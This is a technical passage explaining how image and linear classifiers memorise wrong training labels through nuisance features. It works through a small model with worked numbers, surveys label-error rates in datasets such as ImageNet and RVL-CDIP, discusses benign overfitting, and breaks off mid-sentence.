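# How fitting wrong labels makes classifiers rely on irrelevant features, and what this costs at test time

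## Wrong labels, perfect fits and irrelevant features

An image classifier is a program that learns to name what a photograph shows from examples labelled by people or other programs. Some of those labels are wrong. Suppose a training photograph of a brown cow in a meadow is labelled "camel". Training still pushes the classifier to answer "camel" for it. The cow's outline, its muzzle and the missing hump don't help, because they go with "cow" in the correctly labelled photographs. The classifier has to tie "camel" to something else in the picture without spoiling its answers on other cows, perhaps a fence post at the left edge or the exact grain of the pixels in one corner. A large network has more than enough adjustable numbers to do this, and with enough training it usually will.

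A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use. In this example, the body shape is a signal feature because it predicts the true label in both training and test data. The fence post is a nuisance feature, which carries little or no information about the true label. The ground is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which agrees with the label in most of the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, and most photographs of camels have sand. For the cow in the meadow, the grass counts against "camel" just as the body shape does, so the classifier can fit the wrong label only by using nuisance features. If the cow had stood on a beach, the classifier could also have used the sand.

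### Kinds of label noise, and how common they are

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, and its rate η is the fraction of examples mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines the three standard models of how these errors arise. In symmetric (uniform) noise with K classes, every label is wrong with the same probability η, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability η/(K − 1). With two classes, coded +1 and −1, this means flipping the sign of each label with probability η. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, and a table with entries T(i, j) gives the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. For example, a cow is more likely to be mislabeled "ox" than "camel".

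Instance-dependent noise also varies with the individual input, so a cow half hidden in fog is more likely to be mislabeled than a cow in sunshine. Islam and colleagues produced such noise by degrading images step by step and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. In one photograph, lowering the contrast hides a dog's fur and snout, leaving a silhouette that could be mistaken for a black cat. Some of this noise made two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, fail in ways that a similar amount of noise from fallible raters did not.

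In all three models, the true class is one of the dataset's labels. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) adds open-set noise, where the true class is not among the labels. For example, a llama in a dataset that has only cows and camels must get a wrong label. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) compared four kinds of artificial noise and found that non-uniform open-set noise came closest to the noise in real datasets.

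Measured rates of wrong labels run from under 1% to more than 10%. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel its 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) excluded the images on which the annotators were unsure and counted 11.1%. An older relabelling of the same images gives 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so the rate is uncertain by several percentage points. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Guo puts the share of wrong test labels at 0.8%.

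Those are test labels. Classifiers are fitted to training labels, and people have checked far fewer of these. For ImageNet's training set, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports only an automatic check, in which about 90% of the labels matched a model's predictions. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven annotators inspected all 400,000 scanned pages of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark with 16 document types, over roughly two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with almost the same share in the training set alone. About half of the mislabelled pages fit none of the 16 types, somewhat more than a third belong to a different type, and the rest fit several. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the letters that the annotators relabelled, 84% were memos.

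A model need not memorise errors this consistent. Memorising means fitting a training label in a way that depends on that one example and does not carry over to new ones. If a certain kind of memo is regularly labelled "letter", a model can learn that as a rule and apply it to pages it has never seen. Larson and Leach found that models trained on RVL-CDIP do learn this wrong rule and are confident in it. A model cannot learn a rule for the cow labelled "camel", because nothing about the animal predicts the mistake. A classifier can fit unpredictable errors like this one only through irrelevant features, and an error rate of 10% does not show how many of the errors are of this kind.

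The effect of a labeling error also depends on which class is mistaken for which. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya. The species-diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Recording cattle as a lion can add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common, closely related species changes little.

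### Fitting every label

A classifier interpolates its training data when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so its training error is zero. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data, which usually means more parameters than training examples. Statistics textbooks long advised against interpolating noisy data because a model that fits the noise was expected to predict badly.

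In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily neural networks fit wrong labels. They replaced every label on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but only 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Trained on the true labels, also without data augmentation or other explicit regularization, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes and got 0.11% of the test images right. Some networks also fitted images of random pixels, and began to converge on these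 sooner than on real photographs with random labels.

The intermediate runs are more informative than these extremes about how much wrong labels raise test error. Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all ten. One draw in ten matches the true class, so about 0.9p of the labels were wrong. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of p, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. Between the extremes, then, a network learns what signal is left and memorises the rest. Ortego and colleagues describe the common observation that networks fit correctly labelled images earlier than mislabelled ones.

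Large networks can fit random labels, which a learner that could in effect express only simple rules would fail to do. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that an inability to memorise cannot explain why these networks predict well on real data.

### Linear classifiers and the preference for small weights

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which are much simpler than networks. A linear classifier multiplies each feature x₁, …, x_d by a weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. The classes are coded +1 and −1, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The margin of an example with label y is y(w·x), which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. During training, the recorded label determines which side is correct, even if that label is wrong. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without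 changing any prediction, so comparisons between classifiers use the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²).

A linear classifier can fit any labelling of its training examples if there are at least as many features as examples and no example is a linear combination of the others. If there are more features than examples, it can do so in infinitely many ways. Take one example with two features, x = (1, 1), and a target score of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit it. Of all the weight vectors that fit the training labels exactly, the shortest is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Here it is (½, ½), with a length of about 0.71.

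Gradient descent, the basic training method, finds this vector without anyone asking for it. At each step it changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and in a linear model that change is always a sum of multiples of the training inputs. In the example, weights that start at zero can move only along multiples of (1, 1), and they come to rest at (½, ½). The general argument for squared error, which both Zhang and colleagues and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give, has the same form:

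- Starting from zero, the weights always remain a combination of the training inputs, w = Xᵀα, where the rows of X are the inputs and α holds one coefficient per example.
- Fitting every label requires Xw = y, hence XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution if the inputs are independent.
- Any other weight vector that fits the labels differs from w by some v with Xv = 0. That v is perpendicular to w, so the squared length becomes ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger.

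Keeping the weight vector short favours many small weights over a few large ones. Gradient descent therefore tends to fit a label by spreading weight over every feature that can help, relevant or not.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, the weights therefore grow without end. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that their direction still converges to the maximum-margin solution, the direction of the shortest w with y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example. The loss falls off exponentially with the margin, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Mislabelled examples are likely to be among them, because their signal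 features count against the given label. The direction converges very slowly. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction only as 1/log t, and the weights keep shifting long after the training error has reached zero.

How far this carries over to practice is less settled. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) recounts that an idealised version of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, limits the largest single weight instead of the overall length of the weight vector, but that the small stabilising constant in practical versions can make Adam behave more like gradient descent. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that the schedule of step sizes also matters.

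The results for neural networks are mixed. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that very small networks trained on high-dimensional data end close to the minimum-norm solution. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes a setting in which networks of realistic width do not reach that solution, although the norm of the solution they find falls as the network gets wider. The preference for small weights is therefore proven for linear models but holds only roughly for neural networks.

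A small norm doesn't guarantee good predictions either. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues halved the test error of a minimum-norm fit by preprocessing the images, even though this raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

### Where a cost could appear

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data drawn in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn in a different way, and the gap between the two can be large. The pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and about 92% of them are stamped with an identification code, which is a spurious feature. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it identified the right document type 69% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. When they erased the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. Models that see only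 the page image lost up to 28 points on documents of the same types from other sources. The missing codes cannot explain the whole drop, because those documents are also newer and most never existed on paper.

There are three views of how much fitting wrong labels harms test performance, and they are compatible in principle. The first is that it does little harm on data like the training data. Bartlett and colleagues describe an interpolating predictor as a simple component that predicts well plus a "spiky" one that fits the noise and, in favourable settings, does almost no harm elsewhere. The second is that the weights on nuisance features do harm when the test data change, and that this harm can be large. The third is that the harm is indirect, because wrong labels push the classifier towards shortcuts, which fail wherever the shortcut doesn't match the true label.

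## Why wrong labels are fitted through irrelevant features

All three views start from the claim that a classifier fits an unpredictable wrong label by putting weight on nuisance features. We can check this by hand in a linear model with a single signal feature. We can also calculate how much weight the model puts on the nuisance features, which depends a good deal on how strong the signal is.

### A model with one signal feature

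Each of n training examples has a true class t, which is +1 or −1. The first coordinate of the input, the signal feature, is tμ, so it completely determines the class. The other k coordinates, the nuisance features, form a vector z of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and z is independent of the class. The recorded label y is −t for a random fraction η of the examples (the flipped examples) and t for the rest (the clean examples). There are far more nuisance features than examples.

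A linear classifier puts a weight w₁ on the signal and a vector of weights u on the nuisance features, so its score is w₁μt + u·z. Let a = w₁μ. This is the signal's contribution, the amount by which it moves every score towards the true class. The minimum-norm interpolator gives each example a score equal to its recorded label, so y times the score is 1, and the nuisance features have to make up the difference:

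- On a clean example the signal supplies a, so the nuisance features must supply 1 − a.
- On a flipped example the signal supplies −a, so the nuisance features must supply 1 + a.

The direction of this result does not depend on any assumption about norms. A linear classifier that uses the signal (a > 0) and reproduces a flipped label must get more than a from the nuisance features on that example, whereas it could fit a clean example using the signal alone. Minimising the norm only determines the size of a and the length of u.

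To find the length of u, start with the geometry. The nuisance part of an example has a squared length close to kσ². The inner product of two different nuisance parts is typically about σ²√k, which is smaller by a factor of √k. With 100,000 nuisance features, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.003, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding a small multiple of one example's z to u therefore changes the score of that example and hardly affects any other. Supplying an amount b on one example takes a multiple b/(kσ²) of its z, and the squared length of that piece is b²/(kσ²). Because the pieces are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths add up:

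‖u‖² ≈ (n/(kσ²)) · [(1 − η)(1 − a)² + η(1 + a)²] = (n/(kσ²)) · [1 − 2a(1 − 2η) + a²]

The signal's own weight adds w₁² = a²/μ² to the squared norm. Setting the derivative of the total with respect to a to zero gives

a/μ² + (n/(kσ²)) · (a − (1 − 2η)) = 0

and hence

a = (1 − 2η)/(1 + λ), with λ = kσ²/(nμ²).

The numerator is the average agreement between recorded labels and true classes, which is 1 without noise and 0 when half the labels are wrong. λ measures how weak the signal is. It is small when the signal is strong or many examples share it, because one weight on the signal then helps fit all of them, while the nuisance features must fit each example separately.

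As the signal gets stronger, λ goes to zero, a goes to 1 − 2η, and the squared nuisance norm goes to 4η(1 − η)n/(kσ²). The factor 4η(1 − η) is the variance of the recorded label given the true class, so the nuisance features fit exactly the part of the labels that the signal does not explain.

The only approximation so far is treating the nuisance parts as perpendicular. For Gaussian features, their small overlaps raise the average squared norm to about what it would be with k replaced by k − n. With a hundred times as many features as examples, the increase is about 1%.

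### The model in numbers

Take n = 1,000 examples, k = 100,000 nuisance features, σ = 1, μ = 100 and η = 0.1. The signal feature's value of ±100 is less extreme than it looks beside nuisance features of size 1, because the solution depends only on inner products between inputs. In those products, one coordinate of size 100 is equivalent to 10,000 signal coordinates of size 1 that all agree with the class. The signal makes up about 9% of an input's squared length, and the nuisance features make up the rest.

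Here λ = 0.01 and a = 0.8/1.01 ≈ 0.79, so the nuisance features must supply about 0.21 on each clean example and 1.79 on each flipped one. The bracket in the formula for ‖u‖² is then 0.36, which gives ‖u‖² ≈ 0.0036 and a nuisance norm of about 0.06. Without noise, a would be 0.99 and the nuisance norm about 0.001, so flipping one label in ten makes the norm about sixty times as large. The flipped examples are a tenth of the data but contribute 0.32 of the bracket's 0.36, or about 90% of ‖u‖².

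| Wrong labels, η | Signal contribution, a | Nuisance norm, ‖u‖ | Share of ‖u‖² due to flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.001 | none |
| 0.001 (one example) | 0.99 | 0.006 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.060 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.080 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 60% |

The first few wrong labels have the largest effect. One wrong label among the thousand raises the nuisance norm more than sixfold, and ten raise it twentyfold. After that the norm grows roughly with the square root of η and levels off near 0.1 when half the labels are wrong. At that point the signal is useless and the classifier memorises everything.

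No single nuisance feature matters much in this solution. The signal weight is about 0.008, and a typical nuisance weight is about 0.0002, some forty times smaller. But there are 100,000 nuisance weights, and together they form a vector whose norm is more than seven times the signal weight. For the cow labelled "camel", this corresponds to the faint grain of the whole photograph, not the fence post. On a new example from the same source, the nuisance contributions mostly cancel, so a large nuisance norm need not mean a large test error.

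The sixtyfold increase depends on the strong signal. With μ = 1 and everything else unchanged, λ is 100 and a is about 0.01, so the classifier barely uses the signal. The nuisance norm is 0.0990 without label noise and 0.0994 with it. Wrong labels add almost nothing because the shortest interpolator was already memorising the correct ones. Label noise greatly changes the nuisance weights only if nμ² is well above kσ².

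### The cost of memorising one label

The nuisance parts are nearly perpendicular, so the squared norm is roughly a sum of one term per example, and each term is the amount that fitting that example's label adds. Fitting a clean label adds (1 − a)²/(kσ²), and fitting a flipped one adds (1 + a)²/(kσ²). In the numerical example, the flipped label adds about 74 times as much.

Fitting a wrong label adds 4a/(kσ²) more to the squared norm than fitting a correct one, and this difference is the memorisation cost of a wrong label. The total squared norm also rises by about this amount when one more label is wrong, even after the classifier readjusts its signal weight a, because a small change in a near the optimum has no first-order effect on the norm. The memorisation cost falls as nuisance features become more numerous or more variable, because each example then has more individual variation that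 the classifier can use to fit its label. It rises with a, because the nuisance features then have to cancel a larger contribution from the signal.

Classifiers also use nuisance features to memorise other kinds of example. In the simplest version of open-set noise, a llama in a dataset of cows and camels has a signal coordinate near zero. The nuisance features then have to supply 1 whichever label it gets, which requires a squared weight norm of 1/(kσ²), a bit less than a third of what a flipped label requires. Even a correctly labelled cow needs some memorisation if its body is half out of the frame, because its signal is weaker than usual.

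*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses a closely related model, with one signal feature, one spurious feature and N pure noise features. It writes the weights on the noise features as a weighted sum of the training examples' noise vectors. It defines an example as memorised if its coefficient in this sum has size at least γ²/σ²_noise, where γ is a constant and σ²_noise is the typical squared length of a noise vector. In the notation used here, σ²_noise is kσ², and the coefficients have size (1 − a)/(kσ²) for clean examples and (1 + a)/(kσ²) for flipped ones. With γ = 1, the threshold is 1/(kσ²), so all the flipped examples and none of the clean ones count as memorised.

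That model differs from the small one in two ways. Each noise feature shrinks as more are added, so the weight norm needed for memorising stays the same however large N becomes. The signal feature is also noisy, so a classifier that relies on the signal alone has to memorise some correctly labelled examples as well. The paper concludes that preferring short weight vectors in effect means preferring to memorise few examples, and the argument about shortcuts builds on this.

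### Training for the largest margin gives the same weights

Most classifiers are trained with the logistic loss, so they approach the maximum-margin solution rather than the minimum-norm interpolator. The maximum-margin solution only has to satisfy y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example, while the interpolator has to satisfy y(w·x) = 1. The inequality is a looser constraint, so the maximum-margin solution could in principle have a smaller norm and put less weight on nuisance features.

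*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives a condition under which the maximum-margin solution and the interpolator are the same. Both are sums of training inputs, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with one coefficient αᵢ per example. The maximum-margin problem does not allow negative coefficients. If the interpolator's coefficients are all positive, it also solves the maximum-margin problem, and every example is a support vector, meaning that it lies exactly at the smallest margin.

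In the small model, the coefficients are approximately (1 − a)/(kσ²) on clean examples and (1 + a)/(kσ²) on flipped ones. Both are positive because a lies between 0 and 1 when fewer than half the labels are wrong.

The coefficients also provide an independent check on the formula for a. The signal weight must equal the sum of αᵢyᵢtᵢμ over all examples, in which clean examples count positively and flipped ones negatively. This gives

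w₁ = (nμ/(kσ²)) · [(1 − η)(1 − a) − η(1 + a)] = (nμ/(kσ²)) · (1 − 2η − a).

Setting it equal to a/μ again gives a = (1 − 2η)/(1 + λ). In the numerical example, the 900 clean examples add 187 units to the sum and the 100 flipped ones subtract 179. The flipped examples almost cancel the clean ones, so the signal weight depends on the small difference between them.

These coefficients don't account for overlaps between examples, which could make a coefficient negative. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) restates a test for whether this happens. The test leaves out each example in turn, computes the interpolator from the others, and scores the missing example. If every score lies strictly between −1 and 1, every example is a support vector.

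In the numerical example, a clean example left out in this way has an average margin of about 0.79, and the nuisance features add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This average is roughly 3.4 standard deviations below 1. Among 900 clean examples, the expected number with a margin above 1 is about 0.25, so the two solutions are identical in roughly three datasets out of four. In the rest, one or two examples have a margin above 1 without being memorised themselves, and the weights of the two solutions barely differ. With 200,000 nuisance features instead of 100,000, the expected number of such examples falls to about 0.0002.

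The effect is general. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) first identified it in plots of one-dimensional data and proved that it occurs when there are enough features. Hsu and colleagues report that *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) finds the transition near 2n log n features for Gaussian features of equal variance, or about 14,000 features for a thousand examples.

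The small model needs more than this when it has both label noise and a strong signal, since a larger a leaves a clean example less room below 1. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) simulates two classes that are Gaussian clouds around opposite centres, and finds that the share of examples that are support vectors grows as the centres get closer, which is consistent with this.

Below the transition, the maximum-margin classifier no longer memorises every clean example. It still has to fit the flipped labels, and on those examples the nuisance features must contribute at least 1 + a, as before.

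### Proposition 3 of *Accuracy on the wrong line*

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) propose a formal version of the mechanism in Proposition 3 of *Accuracy on the wrong line* and use it to support one condition of a theorem about changed test data.

Their model is close to the small one. One of its d features carries the signal, and the other d − 1 are standard Gaussian nuisance features. The signal values X₁ are Gaussian with mean v and variance 1. The labels are real numbers instead of classes, so the problem is regression. Each label is the signal value multiplied by a noise factor ξ, which is −1 on flipped examples and +1 on the others. For example, a signal value of 0.3 gets the label −0.3 if the example is flipped and 0.3 otherwise. The classifier is again the minimum-norm interpolator.

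The shortest vector of nuisance weights whose scores equal the noise factors ξ is X⁺ξ, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the nuisance part of the data. The proposition assumes that this vector's length exceeds some constant C with probability at least 1 − β, and that d is at least of order log n. Then, with probability at least 0.9 − β, the interpolator's largest nuisance weight is at least a constant times C. Sanyal and colleagues add that without noise, when every ξ is 1, C must be small, so the guaranteed nuisance weight is much smaller too.

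That comparison with the noise-free case fails because the nuisance coordinates are symmetric around zero. Changing the sign of a whole row of them gives equally likely data, so fitting a random pattern of +1 and −1 with these features is exactly as hard as fitting +1 everywhere. The vector X⁺ξ therefore has the same distribution with and without flips, and any C and β that satisfy the assumption in the noisy case also satisfy it in the noise-free case. An assumption about X⁺ξ alone cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how the labels relate to the signal, which X⁺ξ leaves out.

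The proof in the 2024 preprint has further problems:

- **Mismatched lengths.** The nuisance weights involve X⁺(ξ ⊙ X₁), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both vectors have n entries, one per example, so this expression is sound. The proof then replaces it with (X⁺ξ) ⊙ X₁. The first factor now has d − 1 entries, one per nuisance feature, and the second still has n. The product is undefined unless the two numbers happen to be equal, and even then the replacement is not valid.
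- **An assumption that almost never holds.** The full version of the proposition requires every entry of X⁺ξ to be at least C, where the informal one refers to the vector's length. With Gaussian features each entry is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The chance that all d − 1 are positive is 2^−(d−1), so the guarantee is empty.
- **A bound that is too small.** The proof bounds the squared length of X₁ by 2 log(n/β₁), where β₁ is a small probability. The true value is about n(1 + v²). For a thousand examples with v = 0 and β₁ = 0.01, the bound is 23 and the true value about 1,000. The mistake lets the proof discard a term that it cannot discard. It also makes d of order log n look sufficient, although the formula for the interpolator needs at least as many features as examples.

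Sanyal and colleagues published the paper at a conference in 2025, and its abstract makes the same claims. Their theorem about changed test data takes the size of the nuisance weights as given, so it does not depend on this proof.

The proposition's central idea survives in a corrected form. For any signal weight ŵ₁, the nuisance weights have to fit what the signal leaves over, so they equal X⁺(Y − ŵ₁X₁). The calculation for the small model then goes through with 1 + v² in place of μ². The signal weight is (1 − 2η)/(1 + λ) with λ = d/(n(1 + v²)), and the squared nuisance norm is about

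(n(1 + v²)/d) · [1 − 2ŵ₁(1 − 2η) + ŵ₁²].

The extra factor of 1 + v² in front appears because the labels now grow with the signal.

Unlike the original, this version requires n(1 + v²) to be well above d. With n = 1,000 examples and d = 100,000 features, flipping a tenth of the labels lengthens the nuisance weights by only 0.7% when v = 1, but about sixtyfold when v = 100.

Length is also a better measure here than the largest single weight. The minimum-norm solution spreads its weight evenly over the nuisance features, so even the largest weight is small when there are many of them. It also puts some weight on practically all of them, with or without noise, so wrong labels raise the nuisance sensitivity but not the nuisance density. The density can change only under a training method that sets some weights to exactly zero.

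### When wrong labels need not go through nuisance features

The argument assumes that each example's nuisance features distinguish it from all the others. The assumption fails if the training set contains two identical photographs, one labelled "cow" and the other "camel". A classifier that gives one answer per input cannot fit both labels, so it cannot reach zero training error.

A classifier can fit near-duplicates with opposite labels, but only with large nuisance weights. If two examples of the same class have opposite labels, the nuisance features must create a difference of 2 between their scores, so ‖u‖ must be at least 2 divided by the distance between their nuisance parts. In the numerical example, two unrelated examples are about 447 apart, so the bound is only 0.004. For a pair a hundredth as far apart, it is 0.45. Fitting that one pair would require nuisance weights more than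 seven times as large as fitting all hundred flipped labels together.

The classifier also needs enough features to fit the wrong labels. A linear classifier with far fewer features than examples cannot fit arbitrary labels. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that fitting labels unrelated to the inputs takes about one feature for every two examples, so a linear classifier with fewer features leaves some wrong labels unfitted.

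The nuisance weights do not disappear in that case. With 100 nuisance features instead of 100,000 and the rest of the example unchanged, a least-squares fit fails to reproduce most of the flipped labels, but the norm of its nuisance weights is still about 0.2, compared with zero without label noise. Each nuisance feature correlates slightly with the wrong labels by chance, and the fit uses that correlation. Interpolation forces the classifier to use nuisance features on every flipped example, but noisy labels can increase the nuisance weights even without interpolation.

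A third exception is label noise that follows a pattern in the signal features, like the memos regularly labelled "letter", which a classifier can fit with one rule. The small model can represent this pattern with an extra coordinate that is zero on clean examples and −tτ on flipped ones, where τ is its size. A single weight on this coordinate can supply the missing 1 + a on every flipped example, and it adds (1 + a)²/τ² to the squared norm of the weights. Memorising the flipped examples one at a time adds ηn(1 + a)²/(kσ²). With the numbers used above, the rule adds less once τ exceeds about 32, and its advantage grows with every further example that follows the pattern.

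When label noise depends only on the class, a classifier cannot fit the wrong labels using the signal feature alone. If a tenth of the camels are labelled "cow" at random, the signal feature has the same value on those camels as on the correctly labelled ones, so a classifier that fits both groups has to use other features to tell them apart.

Finally, the model is linear and its signal takes only two values. In photographs, relevant features also vary, so the exact length of a muzzle could identify one particular cow. A linear classifier cannot respond to one precise length without also changing its answer on longer and shorter muzzles. A neural network can, so it could memorise a wrong label partly through a feature that also carries the signal.

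## The case that the cost is small on data like the training data

In the numerical example above, flipping one label in ten makes the nuisance norm about sixty times as large but does practically no harm on new examples from the same source. On a new example, the nuisance features contribute a sum of 100,000 small terms with random signs, which has a typical size of 0.06, while the signal contributes 0.79. The classifier gives a wrong answer only if the nuisance sum opposes the signal and reaches thirteen times its typical size, which in practice never happens.

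### Test error in the small model

A new example of class t has the score at + u·z. Its nuisance part z is independent of the training data, so u·z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖u‖. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore

test error = Q(a/(σ‖u‖)),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. Q(1) is about 16% and Q(3) about 0.13%. This counts errors against the true class. Against test labels with the same noise, the error would be η plus (1 − 2η) times this value.

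Inserting the earlier formulas for a and ‖u‖ gives

(a/(σ‖u‖))² = (k/n) · (1 − 2η)² / [λ² + 4η(1 − η)(1 + 2λ)],

where λ = kσ²/(nμ²) again measures how weak the signal is. If the signal is strong, λ is close to zero and the right-hand side is proportional to k/n, so the error is small when k far exceeds n. If the signal is weak, λ² dominates the denominator and the right-hand side becomes (1 − 2η)²nμ⁴/(kσ⁴). The error is then small only if kσ⁴ stays far below nμ⁴. Together, the two conditions define a window for the number of nuisance features:

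n ≪ k ≪ nμ⁴/σ⁴.

For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and μ = 10 (a weaker signal than before), the window lies between 1,000 and 10,000,000. The table gives the error inside and outside the window, using k − n instead of k to account for overlaps between examples.

| Nuisance features, k | a/(σ‖u‖) at η = 0.1 | Test error, 10% wrong labels | Test error, no wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.42 | 34% | negligible |
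| 2,000 | 1.3 | 9% | negligible |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 0.01% | negligible |
| 100,000 | 5.6 | negligible | negligible |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.80 | 21% | 16% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.25 | 40% | 38% |

The first rows hold for the minimum-norm interpolator only, because with so few features the maximum-margin classifier is a different one.

The classifier fails for different reasons at the smallest and largest numbers of nuisance features. With 2,000, the wrong labels cause the whole error, because fitting them with only two features per example takes large weights. With 10,000,000, the wrong labels add only 5 of the 21 percentage points of error. The rest would remain if every label were correct because, as in the earlier example with a weak signal, the shortest interpolator memorises even the correct labels.

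When the labels are correct, every extra nuisance feature makes the interpolating classifier slightly worse. If 10% of the labels are wrong, adding nuisance features helps until there are about 60,000 of them, because they dilute the effect of what the classifier has memorised.

### Effective rank and the conditions for benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels perfectly and its test error still approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm interpolator. They study regression, so the labels are real numbers, and they measure the harm at test time by the excess risk, which is the average squared error beyond that of the best linear rule.

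The features in their theorem can have any variances. After a rotation that makes the features uncorrelated, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances in descending order. Nobody has to say in advance which directions are signal and which are nuisance. The theorem splits them after the first j directions and measures the remainder by two effective ranks:

r_j = (v_{j+1} + v_{j+2} + …) / v_{j+1}

R_j = (v_{j+1} + v_{j+2} + …)² / (v²_{j+1} + v²_{j+2} + …)

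Both ranks count directions but give less weight to those with little variance. If the remainder has m directions of equal variance, both equal m. For one direction of variance 1 and a hundred of variance 0.01, r is 2 and R is about 4, although there are 101 directions.

The split falls at j*, the smallest j for which r_j is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

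(noise variance) · (j*/n + n/R_{j*})

to the excess risk. Bartlett and colleagues proved this as both an upper and a lower bound, so no better analysis could remove the cost. A further term, for the distortion of the signal, depends on r₀/n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, j*/n and n/R_{j*} all go to zero, and each condition prevents a different failure:

- If r₀/n is large, the nuisance directions together have so much variance that memorising is cheap, and the shortest interpolator neglects the signal. In the small model, r₀/n is λ + 1/n.
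- If j*/n is large, there are too many high-variance directions. The interpolator estimates a weight for each of them much as ordinary regression would, and each estimate picks up about 1/n of the noise variance.
- If n/R_{j*} is large, there are too few low-variance directions to spread the noise over. In the small model, R₁ equals k, so this is the requirement that k far exceed n.

The first condition is stricter than classification needs. For the small model with μ = 10, it requires k to be far below 100,000, but the window above extends towards 10,000,000. At k = 100,000, the signal contribution a is 0.4, half of the 0.8 that would minimise the squared error. The excess squared error is about 0.17, which is large for labels of ±1, but the sign of the score is almost always right. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* showed earlier that a classifier can be accurate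 even when its squared error is poor.

We can also explain why this works by comparison with ridge regression, a standard method that avoids overfitting by penalising the squared length of the weights. In the small model, the interpolator's signal weight equals the weight that ridge regression would choose from the signal feature alone with a penalty of kσ²w₁². The nuisance features therefore also regularise the signal weight. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues call this self-induced regularisation, because it comes from the data and not from the training method.

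How common such data are depends on whether the number of features grows with the number of examples. For infinitely many features with fixed variances, Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that overfitting is never benign if the i-th variance falls as 1/i^α with α above 1. If it falls as 1/(i·log^β i), overfitting is benign only for β above 1, so the variances must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

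The range is much wider if the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The variances of the original features may then fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it were exponentially small, the interpolator would use too many of the original directions before reaching the flat remainder, and j* would no longer be small compared with n.

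### Flipped labels and the largest margin

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a similar result for classification. They studied the maximum-margin classifier on two classes that form clouds around opposite centres m and −m in d dimensions. Up to a small constant fraction η of the labels may be wrong, and an adversary may choose which ones. With high probability, the error on equally noisy test labels is at most

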